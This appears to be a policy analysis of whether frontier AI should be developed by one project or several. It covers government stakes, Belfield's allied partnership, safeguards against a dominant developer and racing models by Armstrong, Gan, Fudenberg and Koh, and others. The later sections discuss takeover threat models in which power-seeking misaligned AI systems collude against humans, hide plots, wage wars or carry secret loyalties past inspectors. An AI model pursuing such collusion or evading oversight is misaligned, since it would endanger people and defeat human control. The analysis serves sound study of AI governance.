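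The dispute gives some support to each side. Because the United States had several developers, one of them could object publicly, lose its military business and continue to grow. For the same reason, its objection did not deprive the government of AI.

China has several strong developers, but they are less independent. Segal writes that Chinese companies and the state sometimes have different interests, but the Communist Party is clearly in command. American companies have more bargaining power, partly because they pay for most of the research. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

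### Closer ties in 2026

The American government has also begun to buy stakes in technology companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, and says the government has committed about $10 billion, most of it for a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. President Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but was concerned about legal problems.

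The government may take stakes in AI developers next. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were interested in public stakes in AI companies. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when it went public, so 5 percent of that company alone would be worth about $100 billion, or ten times what the government has committed to all its stakes so far.

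A 5 percent government stake in a company could weaken competition, even though it would not let the government give the company orders. A Cato analyst told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but could favor companies it partly owns. If it owned 5 percent of every developer, it would have less reason to favor any one of them, but it would profit from the high prices that weak competition allows. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes a former Federal Trade Commission official who thinks the stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage over the industry. A president could use that leverage to regulate the industry or to make it obey.

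Companies and the government are also building and selling together:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, a federal science program, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). It expected the government to add $100 million.
- The Commerce Department has chosen 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad with federal help, each combining hardware, models and other products. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that 19 companies lead them, some of them several groups at once.

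Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, published before the announcement, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies expected to be chosen. The possible benefits it listed included faster export licenses and federal financing. If Anthropic is in one of the groups, the government is promoting its products abroad while keeping them out of the Pentagon.

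The American developers are still separate projects that set their own research plans and compete for customers. But a company that needs the government for export licenses, sales abroad and perhaps capital has more to lose by refusing a president's request. These ties could reduce the number of independent centers of power while the number of developers stays the same.

### The case for one project

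Supporters of a single project also want to prevent misuse of power, but they worry more about theft, reckless competitors and unaccountable companies.

The best argument for one project may be security. If there are several projects, a thief needs to break into only one to obtain a model close to the frontier. If each of four projects had an independent 10 percent chance of a successful theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34 percent. A single project would be safer even if its chance of theft were three times as high as each of theirs, at 30 percent. Forethought agrees that a merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But a merged project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead require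 or provide strong security at every company.

A merger would also end the race among Western companies, though it might intensify the one with China. It would make responsibility clearer, because legislators would know whom to question and could concentrate their few experts on one organization. This is an advantage only if legislators can dismiss the project's leaders. An irreplaceable project may be better able to resist its overseers than a company that the government could abandon for a competitor.

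Belfield proposes a single project that the United States would share with its democratic allies and private companies. He rejects a purely American government project, partly because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars. His model is the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which a private contractor led the work and allies shared the costs, though he warns that the program became notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would grow in five steps:

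1. The governments agree on a trial and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partners train one frontier model under strict security.
3. If this works, they build larger clusters of chips and decide again at each stage, about every one or two years.
4. The partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects. No law would forbid companies to train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership.
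5. The partnership offers inspections or test results to rivals such as China, which would stay outside.

He says the fourth step would take the West "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Licensed companies could then adapt the partnership's models and sell them in their own countries. He compares this with a central plant that enriches uranium and supplies many power stations.

Belfield ranks the allied partnership against a private project and a national one. First place is best.

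| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are his own judgments, and he says he does not aim to settle the debate. The table is also less useful for choosing between one project and several than it appears, because when he weighs the dangers of the fourth step, he compares the partnership with a single private project or a single national one. Four private companies differ from one because they can expose one another's abuses and customers can leave any of them. The ranking supports including allies in a single project more than it supports having a single project.

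The allies' main power would be to object or leave. Belfield expects the American government to make most decisions and its allies to have, at most, a right to be informed and consulted. But the project would need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan, researchers from Britain and Canada, and perhaps energy from France or Scandinavia. If the United States excluded these countries, they could threaten to start their own project. He calls a separate project a weak second choice for them, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection.

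More participants would also make a secret plot harder. During the Manhattan Project, the American government hid part of the spending from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. A project with several governments and companies would have to explain its plans to all of them before they paid, so a leader would have trouble hiding a plan to misuse it.

However, this protection weakens once the partnership has a very powerful system. The chips and the first copy of each model would be in the United States, under American guards, so an ally that left then could lose its access while the project kept both. The US government has already shown that it can restrict a model abroad at short notice. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 and lifted them on June 30. Allies would be safer if they held their own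 copies of the model, as one version of the plan allows, but more copies would also give thieves more targets.

### Forethought's verdict and its doubts

In a rough research note, Forethought concludes that centralization is probably bad on balance, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and probably wouldn't reduce other risks by much. Forethought is very unsure of this. Its firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralization would be good.

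Several of its assumptions could fail. One is that the American government would be able and willing to secure several projects, though Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reliably stop organized criminals or disloyal employees. Others are that regulation could limit reckless racing among Western companies and that a merger would push China to speed up. If China lacked the chips to respond, a merger could instead lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work.

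The verdict also depends on how likely one considers each danger. The researchers who reached it put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a fifth but doubled the risk of a dictatorship from 3 to 6 percent. The merger would lower a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, less than the 3 points it would add to the risk of dictatorship, but it would lower a 40 percent risk by 8 points. Two people who agree on a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they start from different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

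Forethought acknowledges that someone might find a reliable way to limit a single project, though it has seen no convincing plan. Its comparison may also be uneven, setting a realistic merger against unrealistically good regulation of several companies. Either arrangement needs a competent government to go well, so a government that would manage one project badly might also regulate several badly. Forethought is not convinced that centralization is inevitable, but if it is, the useful question is how to design it well. It considers the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement more important than the number of projects.

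### Safeguards against a dominant project

Forethought proposes three measures to keep one developer from gaining a decisive advantage over the others. It thinks these measures could make this risk very low if governments applied them well, though the leading developer would still be hugely powerful.

The most precise proposal would require the leading developer to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, these models would be about a year older than its best. The rule would matter if one developer pulled well ahead, but it would do little among today's leading developers. A seven-week lead corresponds to only about 1.4 times as much effective compute, so the model for sale would be far worse than what competitors already had.

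The rule would also adapt to faster progress. If automated research made effective compute grow a thousandfold a year, a tenfold difference would equal four months of progress instead of a year. But someone would have to measure how much each secret improvement in algorithms added to effective compute, and the leader would have a reason to understate how good its best model was. A tenfold difference might also be enough for the leader to overpower the others if capability rose steeply with compute. Every buyer would have to guard the weights, and would also get any secret loyalty in the model.

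Cheap access to models near the frontier would reach many more people than a sale of weights. It would stop the leader from hoarding its abilities or charging monopoly prices, and would let critics and smaller companies use tools almost as good as the leader's. But the leader would still control the model, and could watch what users did, refuse certain requests or cut users off during a crisis, when they would need it most. There would have to be a rule on who may suspend access and for how long.

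Open access also conflicts with restrictions on dangerous skills. A model that can help defend a country against hackers can also help attack one, so developers already limit some systems to approved customers. A better rule might guarantee full access for several independent institutions, such as courts' technical experts, legislators' advisers and allied governments, and a safer version for everyone else. This would keep the president or the developer from having sole access to the strongest AI advice.

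Outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI is the broadest measure, and the only one that could reveal a secret loyalty before a model spread. Its value depends on who appoints the inspectors. Officials who answer to the president can restrain a company but offer little protection against the president. Judges are more independent, but the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic suggests they may defer to the government when it invokes national security. Inspectors from Congress, allied countries and competing developers would be harder for one person to control, though each group would increase the risk of leaks.

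Inspectors also need the power to block deployment. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* describes National Compute, a platform for sharing computing power that is also intended to offer tests of AI models before government agencies adopt them. Each agency would have its own confidential criteria, so that developers could not train a model to give the right answers. This is a sensible way to test for hidden faults. But the developer would still decide whether to deploy the model, so a failed test would only be a warning.

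## How the number of projects affects racing and loss of control

Several projects can check one another's power, but close competition also leaves each less time for safety work. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this competition to estimate how much danger each additional project adds.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

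Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

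s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this is above 1. More teams means less safety because each team wins less often and so has less to lose from its own carelessness, while cutting corners helps it as much as before.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, which are illustrative values.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
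|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by e. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.1, the winner takes a tenth of full precautions. This is the main reason to worry when the top developers are only weeks apart.

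Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Among five teams that know nothing about capability, not even their own, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent when μ is 2.

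### Gan's three companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race among three companies. The takeoff period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Slower progress leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months.

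Gan assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, both taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then calculates how much the companies would slow down if a common rule held them all to the same research share, set to maximize their joint profit.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
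|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every company also had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent under a common rule and 53.6 percent in a race.

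The companies go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at any company destroys the business of all three, but each company counts only its own loss, which is a third of the damage its speed does to the industry.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

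N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds (0.075 per month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three companies, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest accounts for 7.5. Under a common rule, the figure is only r, or 0.25 percent, because all companies arrive together and one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

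Companies race harder when there are more of them because both parts of the formula grow with N, the number of companies. Each company takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's example, the required reduction is 5.0 percent a month for two companies and 10.6 percent for four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

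These figures are based on the assumption that, at a given speed, the industry is equally dangerous however many companies it has. If each new company instead adds its own hazard, companies may slow down as their number grows. Total risk still rises with each added company in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five companies.

Full openness would slow the companies down. If each published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance every other company's system, so each would have to weigh the whole hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner. They would then move at the same pace as under the common rule.

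In practice, companies are much less open than this. Gan notes that they publish late and keep some research private, so they still compete to some extent, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. Partial openness might even make things worse, because it brings competitors closer together while leaving a prize to compete for. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, closer competitors can take fewer safety precautions without falling behind. Sharing sped research up in Burtsev's model, but he assumed that laboratories would keep up most of their research effort, whereas the companies in Gan's model almost stop theirs.

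The model is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their compute on research, so the model is not evidence that they would race that fast. If a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads companies to settle on 50 percent, because the same total risk is then concentrated in fewer months and hurrying through the dangerous period avoids more exposure. If the contest keeps its original strength, they spend the maximum of 95 percent. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. If that chance is 25 percent, a common rule still reduces the risk, to 3.8 percent.

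A research share of 0.06 percent is also close to a complete halt. The companies would mostly wait while their computing power doubled every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over 69 months. The rule limiting the delay to a year is easier to imagine, but it leaves the risk at 47 percent.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and with more firms, a larger share goes to speed instead of safety. Gan gives each new company its own compute, so the two results depend on different assumptions about resources.

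In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the market exceeds a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the article, when there are few firms, giving them more resources may make them safer, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make firms in a concentrated market less safe.

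The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so they cannot watch one another and adjust, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can watch each other and adjust continuously. Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger unless the best system is above the threshold. A disaster can then happen at any time and would end both companies' profits.

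A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The outcome then depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

| Danger of racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Pacing means that the companies advance no faster than the safety threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising g, the rate at which safety advances, to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Between the limits, both companies would usually be better off pacing, but each has to expect the other to slow down too. The threat to race forever after any breach can keep both pacing.

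*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by all competitors doesn't affect their decisions, leaving only the fear of coming second. This would be right if one company's restraint didn't change the danger, for example because a rival would continue at the same speed anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can change the danger because the rival may respond to it.

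Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that breaks an agreement can race unnoticed until rivals see its new model. With g = 0.5, if rivals see the model three months after the company builds it, the company gains six weeks of full-speed progress before anyone can react. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it by reporting progress before release.

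Information increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. It reduces the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies learn whether a rival is keeping to an agreement and can respond. Disclosure therefore helps most when companies have agreed to slow down, and it could do harm when they have not.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on how dangerous AI is. Real developers disagree about this, and a developer that thinks the danger is small will race even if its competitor would rather slow down.

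### If one system in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to accept some of the risk of racing. They imagine that each new power-seeking AI system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals fit humanity's. People then have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome if one system defeats all the others, whereas if many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer having some allies to taking a single gamble, and point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

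On average, aligned systems hold 10 percent of the power either way. Having many systems is better only if aligned systems with a tenth of the power can get people more than a tenth of what they would have if an aligned system held all of it. This could easily be true if the aligned systems can bargain for human survival, because very powerful systems would give up little by leaving people enough to live on. It would be false if the hostile majority could ignore or destroy the aligned systems.

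A handful of projects would not guarantee an aligned AI as an ally. If each system independently had a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one was aligned would be 34 percent with four systems, 65 percent with ten and 99.5 percent with 50.

The chances are probably not independent, either. Developers use similar methods, train on much of the same text and learn from one another, so a mistake in one system is likely to appear in others. If there were an 80 percent chance that all ten systems turned out the same way, the probability of at least one ally would fall from 65 percent to about 21 percent. If they always turned out the same way, having ten systems would make an ally no more likely than having one.

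Racing could also lower each system's 10 percent chance of being aligned. If each of ten hurried systems had a 4 percent chance, the probability of at least one ally would be 34 percent, even if their failures were independent. A single project that could take its time and had a 40 percent chance of success would be safer. However, if several systems arrive one after another and the early failures are survivable, developers can learn from them, whereas they would have no second attempt if a single system took over the world.

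Conflict among the systems is another danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become civilian casualties of long wars between AIs, and that a one-time gamble might be safer if such wars were likely. If each of nine hostile systems had an independent 5 percent chance of killing everyone, by accident or on purpose, the total risk would be 37 percent unless the aligned system could protect people.

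Aligned systems may also lose ground in peacetime if they spend part of their resources on people. If they start with 10 percent of all resources and grow 9 percent a year while other systems grow 10 percent, their share will fall to about 4 percent after a century.

The hostile systems might make a deal with one another instead of fighting, and exclude people from it, because people would have little to offer that the systems could not take by force. If nine systems divided the world among themselves and enforced the agreement together, the aligned system would face them alone.

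Different designs would make such a deal harder. Systems with different goals have less reason to trust one another, and people could reward any system that exposed a plot. If each of the nine had an independent 20 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that all stayed silent would be 13 percent. But nine copies of one model might all make the same choice. Having many systems therefore helps mainly if they differ from one another, and several developers using the same methods may not produce systems that do.

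### Whether developers can slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

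The leaders' support, which may be self-interested, is some evidence that their companies would like to go slower if their competitors did too. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita saying that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Both could be true, since a limit on the pace of development that makes the race safer could also make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

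A company that pauses or slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. In the baseline case, rivals do not respond to a very small cut, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a company's value. UChicago Harris is more optimistic and reports that competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution.

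On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

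The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

Audits could still make the race safer, though companies may use some of the added safety to go faster. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing companies increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels a quarter to a third of the benefit. The audits would be more useful for pacing if competitors could learn from them how far each company had advanced, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend, but the Accord does not require companies to publish the results.

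The record-level models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that November show no sign of a joint slowdown. But both companies must have started work on them before the Accord, so any slowdown might not be visible yet.

Turning the Accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its speed. If the companies privately agreed to slow down, each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and making it might violate antitrust law. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A legal speed limit with inspections would deal with both the cheating and the antitrust problem, but only for the companies it covers.

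Chinese developers have not signed the Accord, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese developers kept advancing as fast as the frontier does now, China's average lag of seven months would disappear in 14 months. The common rule in Gan's model lengthens the takeoff by 51 months. Chinese developers who depend on American discoveries would slow down too, so the American lead might last somewhat longer than 14 months, but without a treaty it probably would not last long enough to allow a 51-month delay.
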